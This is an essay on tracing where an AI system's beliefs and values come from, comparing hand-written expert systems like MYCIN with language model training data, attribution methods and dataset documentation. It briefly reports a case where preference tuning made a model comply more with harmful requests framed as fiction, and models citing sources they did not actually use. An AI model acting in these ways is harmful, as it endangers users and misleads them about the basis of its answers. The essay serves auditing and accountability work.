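# Where an AI system's knowledge comes from, and whether its origin can be audited

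## Where a system's beliefs and values can come from, and what it means to trace them

The provenance of an AI system's knowledge is the history of who wrote or chose it, when and in what form, and what steps turned it into an answer. If a hospital finds its software giving bad advice about a drug, it needs to know where the advice came from to correct it at the source.

Software can get such advice in four ways. A person can write it as a rule, with a condition and a conclusion, that the program executes as written. A person can put it in a dataset that the program learns from. Training can leave it in the weights, the numbers in a neural network that determine its outputs. Or the program can look it up in a retrieval corpus, a collection of documents it searches when it answers. The second and third ways overlap, because a training dataset affects an answer only through the weights that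 training produces. The distinction still matters for auditing, because nobody can read several billion weights in the sense that an auditor can read a dataset.

### One piece of advice in four forms

Doctors generally avoid giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight because it can permanently discolour their teeth. In the 1970s a team at Stanford built this advice into MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for infections. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, by team member William Clancey, gives the rule in English as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The program checks the age and draws the conclusion. Deleting the rule removes the advice, unless another rule repeats it. Clancey's later paper, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System"* (1993), quotes the rule with the age as seven. The rule may have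 changed, or Clancey may have misremembered it; a dated printout of the program would settle the question.

The same advice exists in ordinary sentences that can end up in training sets. StatPearls, an online medical reference, links tetracycline to tooth discoloration in children under eight and advises clinicians not to give it to them. A large dataset may hold thousands of such sentences from textbooks, leaflets and forum posts, some with exceptions and some wrong. The people who assemble the dataset may approve a medical reference as a source without seeing the line about tetracycline. They may also add the advice on purpose, for instance by pairing a parent's question with an ideal answer.

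After training, a network given a question about a six-year-old with an infection assigns a low probability to text that recommends tetracycline and a higher one to text that warns against it. The weights produce this tendency without containing a sentence that states it. The same weights also help produce answers on unrelated subjects, and none of them is labeled with an author or a date.

Finally, the system may take the advice from a page it has just looked up. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Tetracycline (Systemic)*, a leaflet from a New York cancer hospital, tells parents that the drug is generally not for children younger than eight. A slightly different search might return *Clinical Care of Rocky Mountain Spotted Fever*, from the CDC, the US public health agency. It recommends doxycycline, another tetracycline-class antibiotic, as the treatment of choice for this tick-borne disease at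 every age, including under eight. Other antibiotics carry a higher risk of death, and one study found that five- to ten-day courses of doxycycline did not stain permanent teeth. A system that applied the tetracycline advice to the whole drug class would withhold the right drug from a child who might die without it. An engineer can edit a rule or replace a page in minutes, but correcting a mistake in the weights may require new training.

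### How a language model is made

Most current systems that answer in prose are language models, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Olmo 3 is a good example because the Allen Institute for AI, which built it, published the data and intermediate versions from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual token slightly more probable. The model learns much of what it can state about medicine at this stage. Two shorter stages follow. The first, called "midtraining", uses 100 billion tokens of text selected for mathematics, code and general knowledge. The second uses another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to accustom the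 model to long documents.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using far less text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts with complete answers. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and its weights shift towards the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This last stage is harder to audit because the model learns from its own output, so an auditor would look for human decisions in the choice of prompts and the scoring method. This sequence is common. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same stages for another fully open model, with a saved version from each.

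A model receives more material when it is used. The company running it usually supplies a system prompt, which contains standing instructions placed ahead of the user's first message. People write these instructions, but they differ from MYCIN's hand-written rules because the model may fail to follow them. Retrieval then adds documents. In a single reply about tetracycline, the number eight could come from pretraining, the cautious tone from preference tuning, the suggestion to ring a paediatrician from the system prompt, and the citation from a page fetched a second earlier. A hand-written filter might also remove any dosage before the user sees the reply.

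### What counts as a belief or a value

"Belief" here means a stable pattern in what a system asserts, and "value" means a stable pattern in what it prefers or does. Neither word implies inner experience. Researchers can test whether models have patterns stable enough to count as beliefs or values.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested it for beliefs. They took 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For every case they put 16 differently framed requests to the model, some for a probability, some for a decision, some for a bet. Then they asked whether a single number *z* between 0 and 1, standing for the model's degree of belief, could account for all the responses. For a yes-or-no decision *j* their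 formula is

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(*z*)

where *a*ⱼ = 1 means that the model said yes, logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the two constants describe how readily and how sharply that decision responds to the belief. Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's responses to a new case and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models the predictions put responses in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, and for weaker models much less often. So to say that a strong model believes a patient has kidney disease is a useful shorthand: it predicts what the model will do when someone phrases the matter differently. The beliefs also moved while a model reasoned, which means that some of them belong to a single conversation and would be missing from the next.

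Values look less steady. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices between paired options from five models and varied the task in which the choices appeared: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script, or no task at all. The broad ordering of outcomes stayed the same across tasks, but the rates at which models traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. The two experiments differ too much in method to show that beliefs are generally firmer than values. But they give an auditor a reason to record the task and wording before looking for a preference's origin, because the preference may disappear in another setting.

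The tetracycline advice contains a value as well as a fact. It treats permanently stained teeth as a harm worth avoiding, and the doxycycline guidance gives that harm less weight when the alternative is a fatal infection.

### Four questions about one behaviour

Suppose a system declines to recommend tetracycline for a six-year-old. Asking where that refusal came from can mean asking at least four things: which item the system used, who put it there and when, why they thought it was right, and what would change if someone removed it. An auditor may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others.

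Tracing a belief to the item it came from requires first choosing how large an item should be. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists studies that assign responsibility to single tokens, phrases, training examples, groups of examples or whole domains of text. For MYCIN the item is a numbered rule, but for a language model it could be one sentence in a leaflet or the entire paediatric literature, and both answers could be correct.

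Authorship can also be complicated. Clancey once labelled a printout of MYCIN's rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." The second label names three doctors. Text from the web is harder to attribute, because one person wrote the page, another collected it and a third approved the collection for training, quite possibly without any of them knowing of the others.

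Reasons are missing from records more often than any other information. Clancey found that the justifications for MYCIN's rules were not in the rule base, and that physicians who followed a rule often could not explain why it was correct. A complete log of who entered each rule and when would not have supplied those justifications.

The question about removal could refer to several different experiments, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three. Let θ be the trained weights and *f* a measure of the model's behaviour, such as how often it advises against tetracycline for young children.

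- Removing a document *d* asks for *f*(θ₋d) − *f*(θ), where θ₋d are the weights that training would have produced without it.
- Reweighting asks how fast *f* changes as *d* counts very slightly more in training. This is what an influence function estimates.
- Replacing the mixture of data asks for *f*(θ_w′) − *f*(θ_w), where *w* and *w*′ are the old and new mixtures.

An estimate of one of these does not justify a conclusion about another. If ten thousand pages warn against tetracycline, removing one will probably have no measurable effect, though all ten thousand together may have produced the behaviour.

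### Support and cause

Engineers use "attribution" for two different things. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls them corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports what the system said. The source may match the output word for word, paraphrase it, or logically imply it. It need not have been in the training data, and it would support the same answer equally well if a different model gave it.

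Contributive attribution identifies the data that caused a system to give a particular answer. Worledge and colleagues define it by comparison with a model trained without the source. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A document contributed to that answer if a model trained without it would answer "At least 3,000 kilometers". If that model would instead answer 3,475,000 metres, the document did not contribute on this test, because the meaning is the same. A looser test counts any significant change in the probability the model gives to its original answer, whether or not the meaning changes. Worledge and colleagues note that existing methods use the looser test, which is easier to compute but harder to interpret.

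The sources that support a model's answer can differ from the training data that influenced it. StatPearls supports a model's warning about tetracycline even if no part of StatPearls was in its training data. Matlin and colleagues report from earlier tracing work that some of the training examples with the most influence on a factual answer never state the fact. Those examples make a certain kind of answer, or a certain name, more likely.

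Worledge and colleagues apply the causal definition only to training data, but the same gap exists for retrieved pages. Suppose a model learned in pretraining that the age limit is eight, then receives the hospital leaflet, answers "eight" and cites the leaflet. The citation is accurate, but the leaflet may not have affected the answer. If it didn't, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) would call the citation post-rationalized. One can check by changing the age in the leaflet to twelve and asking again. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used edits like this in *Cited but Unused* and found that between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the claims they could test came from memory, depending on the model. In the larger models, nearly all of those claims still carried a citation.

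### What an audit needs

To trace a behaviour to its cause, an auditor needs a record of what went into the system, access to that record, a way to test causation, and enough money to run the test. Ai2 (2026) describes a case where all four were present. Preference tuning had made Olmo 3, the institute's own model, more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions framed as fiction. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, traced part of the change to individual training pairs in which the preferred answer leaned towards compliance and the rejected one towards refusal. Its researchers could read the pairs because Ai2 had published them, and could change the data, retrain the model and compare the result with the official version. This is Ai2's own account of the benefits of its openness, but the logic of the test is sound.

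Few models allow as much. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, sorted 41 openly available model releases by how much access outsiders got to the materials behind them. For 27, developers released the weights but gave only limited access to those materials. For the other 14, they gave substantial access to training code and data, or enough information to reproduce the work. The audit did not cover closed commercial models, whose weights are not released.

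An audit can be too expensive to carry out even when the record is perfect. One full run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, at a cost that Ettinger and colleagues put at $2.75 million. Post-training took roughly nine of those days. A well-funded group could therefore afford to remove a preference pair and repeat the later stages, but removing a pretraining document and starting again costs nearly as much as building the model. Even then, a single repeat may not show whether the removed data made a difference, because training involves chance and two runs on identical data can differ. Testing the effect of a retrieved page only requires editing the page and running the query again.

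People who build and study these systems disagree about how to respond to such demands. Some would keep important knowledge in hand-written rules. Others would document the training data and make it searchable, calculate how each example changed the weights, or store knowledge in a corpus where anyone can look it up and delete it. A more sceptical group argues that many learned behaviours have no traceable origin. The main disputes are whether influence estimates correctly predict what happens when data are removed, whether values can be traced the way facts can, and whether outsiders can check the record.

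## The case for hand-written rules

Knowledge engineers, the programmers who built systems like MYCIN, interviewed specialists and wrote down what they learned as rules. They argued that if each belief in a program is a separate statement that somebody wrote, anyone who finds a wrong conclusion can trace it to the statement behind it and correct it there. MYCIN executed its rules as written, whereas a language model can fail to follow its written constitution, a document of principles that developers use in training.

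The demand for this kind of tracing came partly from disappointment with a program that made good decisions. In 1973 the MIT researcher G. Anthony Gorry reviewed his group's program for diagnosing acute kidney failure, which used decision analysis, a way of choosing actions by weighing the probabilities and values of their outcomes. Gorry thought doctors would also need a program to identify the steps and facts it had used, so that an expert could correct any of them. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team acknowledges a large debt to Gorry's essay. The team later surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations first among the requirements for an acceptable consulting program. Physicians are also legally and morally responsible for treatment, so they have to understand the advice well enough to answer for following it.

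### How MYCIN traced a conclusion

According to MYCIN's Rule 009, if an organism is round and gram-negative, meaning that it does not hold a particular laboratory dye, there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes one cause of meningitis. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) prints the rule in English and in LISP, the programming language in which MYCIN ran it. The LISP conclusion reads `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. CNTXT stands for the organism being examined, and 800 is the strength of the conclusion in thousandths, or 0.8.

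The engineers built every rule from a library of only 60 components, such as CONCLUDE, so a single mechanism could translate any rule into English. An auditor reading the English was therefore reading a direct translation of the code that ran. The program could also search its rules by their parts. To list every rule that might identify *Neisseria*, for example, it looked for that word in the right slot of each conclusion.

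The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (known to be false) and +1 (known to be true). When several pieces of evidence favour the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them with the formula

new = old + *c* × (1 − old)

where *c* is the strength of the new evidence, which is lower if the rule's own conditions are uncertain. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the user had entered *E. coli* as a possibility with certainty 0.3. One rule raised this to 0.47, another to 0.55 and another to 0.74. The formula implies that the step from 0.3 to 0.47 needed a contribution of about 0.24, because 0.3 + 0.24 × 0.7 is roughly 0.47. MYCIN could print the whole sequence, so a doctor who found 0.74 too high could see how much of it came from each rule and how much from the user.

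MYCIN reached conclusions by backward chaining, which means it worked backwards from a goal such as identifying an organism. It found the rules that could conclude something about the goal and checked their conditions. Each unknown condition became a new goal, with its own rules to try, until the program reached something that only the user could supply. The program saved this process as a rule trace called a "history tree", with one node for each goal. Each node listed any question the program had asked, the rules it had tried, and why any of them had failed.

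Scott and colleagues show a user exploring the tree during a consultation. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. MYCIN prints Rule 037 and the conditions it has already confirmed: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, the rule assigns a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. The user types WHY again, and MYCIN prints the rule one level up, Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism.

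MYCIN's HOW command goes down the reasoning tree. When the user asks how MYCIN established the organism's oxygen needs, it cites Rule 027. When the user asks about the gram stain, it prints "You said so" and refers to question 11.

That last reply matters for an audit because it helps the auditor tell a bad rule from a bad input. If the laboratory had misread the stain, an engineer could search the rules and never find the fault. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion. If a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it would look for the rules that might have led to that diagnosis and report what had kept them from applying.

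The published example contains a mistake that a reader can find nearly fifty years later with only the rule and the log. The history tree shows Rule 009 failing on its first condition, the gram stain. But the user had reported a gram-negative organism, which satisfies that condition. The rule should have failed on shape, because it requires a round organism and the user's was a rod. The mistake may be only in the drawing of the tree.

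### Repairing the rule behind an error

The knowledge engineers also wanted experts who could not program to be able to fix the faulty rules they found. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that guided experts through repairing MYCIN's rules.

In a demonstration, Davis deleted one of MYCIN's rules, removed all references to it, and then played an expert who has to find out what is wrong. MYCIN gave *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as the likely causes of a patient's blood infection. Davis answered that the list should include *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* but not *Pseudomonas*.

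TEIRESIAS started from the wrong answer and printed the rule behind it, Rule 184. Davis approved the rule but said that one of its conditions, that the organism's family be unknown, should have failed. He thought MYCIN should have been able to work out that the organism was one of the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then printed the two rules that might have reached that conclusion and marked where each had stopped. One applied only to infections caught in hospital, and the other only when the gram stain was unknown. Davis agreed that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient. So a rule was missing, and TEIRESIAS could state that it had to conclude that the organism was one of the Enterobacteriaceae.

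Davis typed a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS mistranslated it at first, turning two conditions into four, and Davis corrected it. The final version, Rule 383, applies when a patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample comes from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism entered through the gut. It assigns strength 0.8 to the conclusion that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then reran the case, and all three errors disappeared. With the family known, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule that needed the family could identify *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

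The fault was staged and Davis knew the answer in advance, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a doctor facing an unplanned error would find the right repair. But the method of elimination is sound, and it can find a missing rule, which is harder than finding a faulty one. It works because the program can list every rule that could have produced the missing conclusion, something nobody can do with the weights of a neural network.

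TEIRESIAS also recorded the provenance of each new rule. For Rule 383 it stored the author (Davis), the date (December 18, 1975), the patient whose case had prompted the rule, and a reason. It required a reason because the project's experts had sometimes found old rules that seemed to make little sense and wondered why anyone had added them.

The record is good, but it lists a single human author for a rule that a program partly drafted. The condition about the gut came from TEIRESIAS, which had found that most rules of this kind mention where the organism entered the body. It proposed adding such a clause and filled in "GI", for gastrointestinal, from the current patient's data. Davis accepted with a keystroke.

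Rule numbers can also mislead without a record of changes. In the session with TEIRESIAS, Rule 184 supports *Pseudomonas* with strength 0.3. Scott and colleagues print what looks like the same rule, under the same number, with strength 0.1. Somebody probably revised the rule. An auditor investigating a particular consultation would need to know which version was running that day.

### Withdrawing a belief and whatever rests on it

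TEIRESIAS checked a repair by running the whole consultation again. That is cheap for one patient, but not for a program that has drawn thousands of conclusions from a premise that turns out to be false. In the 1970s researchers developed truth maintenance to deal with this. A program with truth maintenance stores, alongside each belief, the other beliefs that justify it. Take three beliefs about a patient:

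1. The patient is six years old. The admission form gives this age.
2. The patient is under eight. Belief 1 justifies this.
3. The patient should not have tetracycline. Belief 2 and the tetracycline rule justify this.

If a nurse discovers that the form belongs to another child, the program withdraws belief 1. Belief 2 then has no justification, so the program withdraws it too, along with belief 3, which depends on it. The tetracycline rule stays because it never depended on the form. If the program had also been given a birth certificate showing that the patient was under eight, belief 2 would have had another justification, and the program would have kept beliefs 2 and 3.

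de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, made the dependence easier to read. ("TMS" stands for truth maintenance system.) Earlier systems marked each belief as currently in or out. De Kleer's attaches to each belief a label listing the sets of basic assumptions that are enough to support it. Taking the tetracycline rule for granted, belief 3 has two sets in its label, one containing the form and the other the birth certificate. To learn whether the belief would survive without the form, an auditor checks whether any set leaves the form out. This is a removal test with an exact answer, and nobody has to run the program again. It also deals with redundancy, since a fact that ten documents independently support has ten sets in its label.

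The labels also limit the damage from contradictions, which matters because in classical logic a contradiction lets you prove anything. Suppose a hospital has mixed up two patients, so that the program holds a child's form and an adult's chart under one name. The form implies that the patient is under eight, and the chart implies an adult. Following de Kleer's method, the program would record that the two documents cannot both belong to this patient. If it had calculated a dose from the weight on the form and the kidney results on the chart, that dose would lose its support because it depends on both. Conclusions that rest on only one of the documents would remain available, each under its own assumption, until someone finds out which document is wrong.

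The drawback is the bookkeeping, because *n* assumptions can form 2ⁿ possible sets, and labels can grow very quickly as a problem becomes more complicated. In *(A)TMS in Expert Systems*, Paulokat (1992) introduced a workshop on the subject by observing that the theory seemed very promising, but that many problems arose when people tried to fit it into working programs.

### The reasons missing from the trace

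The most damaging criticism of rule traces came from inside the MYCIN project. Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped them. When a user typed WHY, MYCIN showed which rule needed the information it had requested, but it could not explain why the rule was right.

The tetracycline rule goes straight from the patient's age to the advice. Clancey reconstructed the steps between them: the drug settles in growing bones, this discolours the teeth, discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body, and so the doctor should avoid the drug. None of these steps is in MYCIN, so the rule trace omits them even though it includes every step the program took.

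Knowing the reason for a rule matters when the rule should be broken. As Clancey pointed out, tetracycline will not kill a child but the infection might, and a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can break it deliberately. The guidance to give young children doxycycline for Rocky Mountain spotted fever rests on the same kind of comparison. Somebody could add that exception to MYCIN as another rule, but the program could never derive it from the rule it had.

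Clancey also described a fungal meningitis that turned up unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught it by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried the organism to the coast. A rule that checks for a visit to the valley would miss these patients, while a doctor who understands why the visit matters could adjust.

It is hard to say how much of the reasoning behind its rules a program should store. An explanation of the tetracycline rule can go as deep as the theory of chemical bonds, but most people are satisfied long before that. Some rules, such as the one that a male patient is not pregnant, hardly need a reason. Others have reasons that are false but still useful. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose, even though research had discredited this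 account.

Clancey found other unlabelled knowledge in the rules. One rule about meningitis in alcoholics first checks that the patient is over 17. The age condition is there to stop the program from asking about a child's drinking, but in the rule it looks like medical evidence, just like the other conditions. The order of the conditions and the order of the rules both affected which questions came first. The rules were simply in the order in which people had entered them, so the reason MYCIN considered one kind of meningitis before another was often that someone had entered that rule earlier.

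According to Clancey, the certainty factors in rules about causes generally mix an estimate of probability with a judgment about costs and benefits, including how important it is to consider a disease when choosing treatment. An auditor can easily find a strength of 0.4 in a hand-written rule. Unless the rule's author recorded the two parts separately, though, the auditor cannot tell how much of the number reflects a belief about how likely the disease is and how much reflects a view about the harm of missing it.

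### Recording the reasons as well

One response is to record the reasons for each step as people write the program, while they still know them. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* describes the problem much as Clancey does. Programmers need to know why a step is reasonable to write it, but they leave that knowledge out because the finished code works without it, so translating the code into English cannot recover it.

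Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, used a program to write the advisory system. *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems* (Wallis and Shortliffe, 1981) outlines how this worked for a system that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. An expert supplied information to a component called the Writer, which built the system and recorded its decisions. XPLAIN drew its explanations from that record, a model of the subject, and a set of general principles.

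Such a process could produce the tetracycline rule along with the reasons for it. The model would link the drug to growing bones, and from there to stained teeth. The program would also have a general principle of avoiding drugs that cause lasting harm when a safer one will do. The Writer would apply the principle to the model, produce the rule about young children, and save the derivation. If researchers later found that some drug in the class did not stain teeth, an engineer could look up which rules depended on that link and derive them again. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes the system at greater length, and a successor project, Explainable Expert Systems, extended the idea of keeping the development history.

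This answers Clancey's objection only where the expert can supply the reasons, and Clancey had met plenty of physicians who could not explain rules they followed. It also requires more work from the expert, who now has to state a theory of the subject as well as the rules of thumb.

Wallis and Shortliffe tried a less demanding approach. Their prototype stored causal links where the builders had them, and the builders could attach a short written justification to any rule they chose not to break down further. The user gave an expertise level from 1 to 10, and the program used this to select which steps to display. A beginner who asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones learned that it raises the calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, the program added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. Both answers came from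 the same stored chain, so the short one left out steps without contradicting the long one.

Clancey later came to doubt that a rule has one objective justification. People can produce any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change, so on his later view they should record what was wrong with the previous version when it was used. Davis's reason for Rule 383 is of this kind. He wrote that the system had failed to work out the organism's family and that this had let Rule 184 reach a wrong conclusion, but he gave no medical justification. An engineer who wants to delete Rule 383 could learn from this which error might return, but a doctor could not learn whether the rule is true. An auditor needs both kinds of reason, and people filling in a single box labelled "reason" may well give only one.

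### Thousands of rules

Unlike MYCIN, which was a research project, XCON was used commercially, though it began as a research program called R1. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers with so many options that most orders were unique, and XCON worked out how to configure them. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown over seven years to 6,200 rules, of which about half changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new language, RIME, to make maintenance easier.

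Wright (1993) calls this upkeep the most serious drawback to emerge after DEC began using the system in 1981. Much of it was unavoidable. DEC estimated that 40 to 50 percent of the product knowledge changed each year, and any system that configured its computers would have had to keep up. But the engineers also had to keep the rules consistent with one another, and that work can grow faster than the number of rules. With 6,200 rules there are about 19 million pairs. Most pairs don't interact, but someone who edits a rule has to know which other rules interact with it.

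The TEIRESIAS demonstration has a small example of the difficulty. Adding Rule 383 changed when Rule 184 applied, although nobody had edited Rule 184 and Davis had just confirmed that it was correct. The repair was meant to have that effect, but in a larger system a new rule can stop an old one from applying by accident, and the old rule's author may not know. A rule trace reveals the interaction only after it has happened, and only if someone examines a case where it occurred.

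The claim that people can correct each rule by itself is only partly true. Clancey (1982) reported in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that people other than the original authors found MYCIN's rules difficult to modify. When Clancey's group reorganised the rules into a successor, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with those authors to untangle them. The meanings of terms had also changed. "Significance" had come to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. The program still gave good answers, because each author only needed the term to have the right effect. Someone checking the rules one at a time could easily have missed the change.

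There is little evidence about long-term upkeep, because few of these systems lasted long enough to need it. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a system that turned astronomers' proposals into the details needed for scheduling, and calls it one of very few rule-based systems ever to have entered operation.

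Cyc shows that a hand-written system can grow far beyond 6,200 rules. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing it down, including things that nobody bothers to tell an adult, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. Over the following decades, his team accumulated tens of millions of statements, but this took more than a thousand person-years of work. Even at that size, Cyc never handled the range of questions that people now ask language models.

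### Rules alongside language models

Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended hand-written rules in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). Language models, they argue, produce plausible text without a reliable chain of reasoning. A system like Cyc can display every step of an argument and document where the knowledge in each step came from. They accept that a logic rich enough to express whatever people can say in English tends to make reasoning far too slow. Many engineers settle for a knowledge graph, which stores facts as simple links, such as one from tetracycline to the side effect of stained teeth. A link can include its source, but simple links are poorly suited to rules with conditions and exceptions. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc has ways around the speed problem, and they propose combining systems like it with language models. The language model would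 supply fluency and breadth, and the rules would supply reasoning that people can check.

This claim is more modest than the one made in the 1970s, because it requires people to write down only the part of a system's knowledge that someone will need to audit, rather than all of it. A hospital could let a language model talk to parents and still keep its few hundred rules about dangerous prescriptions in a form a pharmacist can read.

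The weak point in combining a language model with hand-written rules is the translation from the user's words into the facts the rules need. Suppose a parent writes that her son has just started third grade. The model has to turn this into an age before the tetracycline rule can apply, and it may choose seven, eight or nine. Every step after that can be traced fully to a rule. MYCIN could end its trace with "You said so", because the user had typed the answer to a specific question. In the combined system, the trace ends at the model's interpretation of what the parent wrote, which comes from its weights. Asking the parent for the child's age would fix this case, but it would also make the system a little more like MYCIN.

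Language models can also draft the rules. Amazon Web Services released a product called Automated Reasoning checks in August 2025. It uses a language model to turn a company's policy document into logical rules, which staff can inspect and edit, and then tests a chatbot's answers against them. Machine drafting can reduce the labor that made XCON and Cyc difficult to sustain. People still have to check the rules, though, and someone who approves several hundred in an afternoon has not thought about each one the way its author would have.

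Using a language model to draft rules also makes authorship harder to record. Davis's name is on a condition that TEIRESIAS proposed, and a log of machine-drafted rules could contain many more entries like that. An auditor would need each rule's entry to include the passage it came from, the version of the model that drafted it, and the person who approved it. That person should also supply the reason for the rule, because a language model will readily write a convincing justification whether or not anyone adopted the rule for that reason.

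## The case for documented and searchable training data

Even if a hospital keeps some of its knowledge in hand-written rules, most of a language model's medical answers to parents will still come from training. Although nobody wrote the model's weights, people wrote most of the training data, and other people collected it, cleaned it and chose to train on it. Advocates of documenting and publishing training data argue that a model's learned beliefs originate in that data, so an auditor needs a record of what those people did and a way to search the text.

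### Lineage, and where it stops

Database researchers have studied such records for decades. W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, has a standard for them called PROV. *The PROV-JSONLD Serialization* (Moreau and Huynh, 2024) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data. In a hospital, an entity might be a table of prescriptions, an activity might be running the script that merges it with the admissions table every night, and a person might be the engineer who wrote the script.

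Fine-grained lineage, the most detailed kind of record, identifies which rows of the source tables contributed to a result, and how. Suppose someone searches a hospital's database for every child under eight who received tetracycline and gets one name. The lineage of that name is the row with the patient's age, the row with the prescription, and the operation that joined them by patient number. If the patient is actually eighteen, the lineage shows which row to correct. For a query this simple, it also gives the exact result of the removal test, which is that deleting either row removes the name.

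Keeping lineage takes a lot of resources. Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows* that in systems that process continuous streams of data, the lineage can grow faster than the data.

Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026) observe in *PROXAI* that lineage tools usually stop at the "model training boundary". An engineer can find out how a row of training data came to look as it does, but not which of the model's outputs it affected, which an auditor would also want to know. Their program, PROXAI, tries to cross this boundary by starting from a bad prediction and using influence scores to estimate which training rows affected it most. It then finds those rows in a lineage graph and follows them back through every step that prepared them.

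Suppose a model trained on hospital records recommends adult doses for toddlers. The scores might pick out fifty rows, and the graph might show that one script had treated ages in months as ages in years. An engineer could fix the script, retrain the model and see whether the doses improve. Software logged most steps in this chain as they happened, but the link between the model's output and the training rows is an estimate. If the estimate picks the wrong rows, the graph will give an accurate history of data that had nothing to do with the error. Another limitation is that PROXAI works on tables, which are far tidier than the web pages in a pretraining corpus.

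### Datasheets

Lineage can show how a row reached its present form without showing why anyone created the dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed a document that would explain this. They took the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

A datasheet's questions cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, as well as its uses, distribution and maintenance. They include who made the dataset, on whose behalf, and who funded it. Others cover who collected the data and how much they were paid, whether the subjects consented, and whether the makers kept the raw data after cleaning it. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers, so a datasheet could record some of the reasons that Clancey found missing from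 MYCIN.

A datasheet is a statement by the people who made the dataset, and a reader has to trust them or check their claims. Gebru and colleagues do not intend datasheets for provenance or version tracking, or as proof of what a dataset contains. They also don't want a program to fill in the datasheet, because its main purpose is to make the creators think about what they are doing while they can still change it.

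That is reasonable for one dataset, but a developer may train on hundreds, many of them assembled from others. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore wrote a program instead, which compiles a "Data Provenance Card", something like a bibliography for a collection of datasets. The card lists sources, creators, licences and languages, and anyone who merges two collections can also merge their cards. The two documents suit different kinds of information, because a program can copy a creator's name from one record to the next but can't supply a reason that nobody wrote down.

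### How good the existing records are

Mahari and colleagues built their cards from an audit of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 popular collections. The auditors concentrated on licences, the terms on which creators let others use their data. A licence has little to do with what a model learns, but it is one of the simplest facts to record about a dataset, so if it gets lost in copying, subtler information probably does too.

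Licence information is often lost. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where developers find datasets, listed no licence for 69 to 72 percent of the audited datasets. The auditors reduced this to about 30 percent by checking the creators' own papers and pages. They also report that 66 percent of the Hugging Face licences they analysed were listed under the wrong category of use, and that the three sites' listings were too permissive in 29, 27 and 16 percent of cases, respectively.

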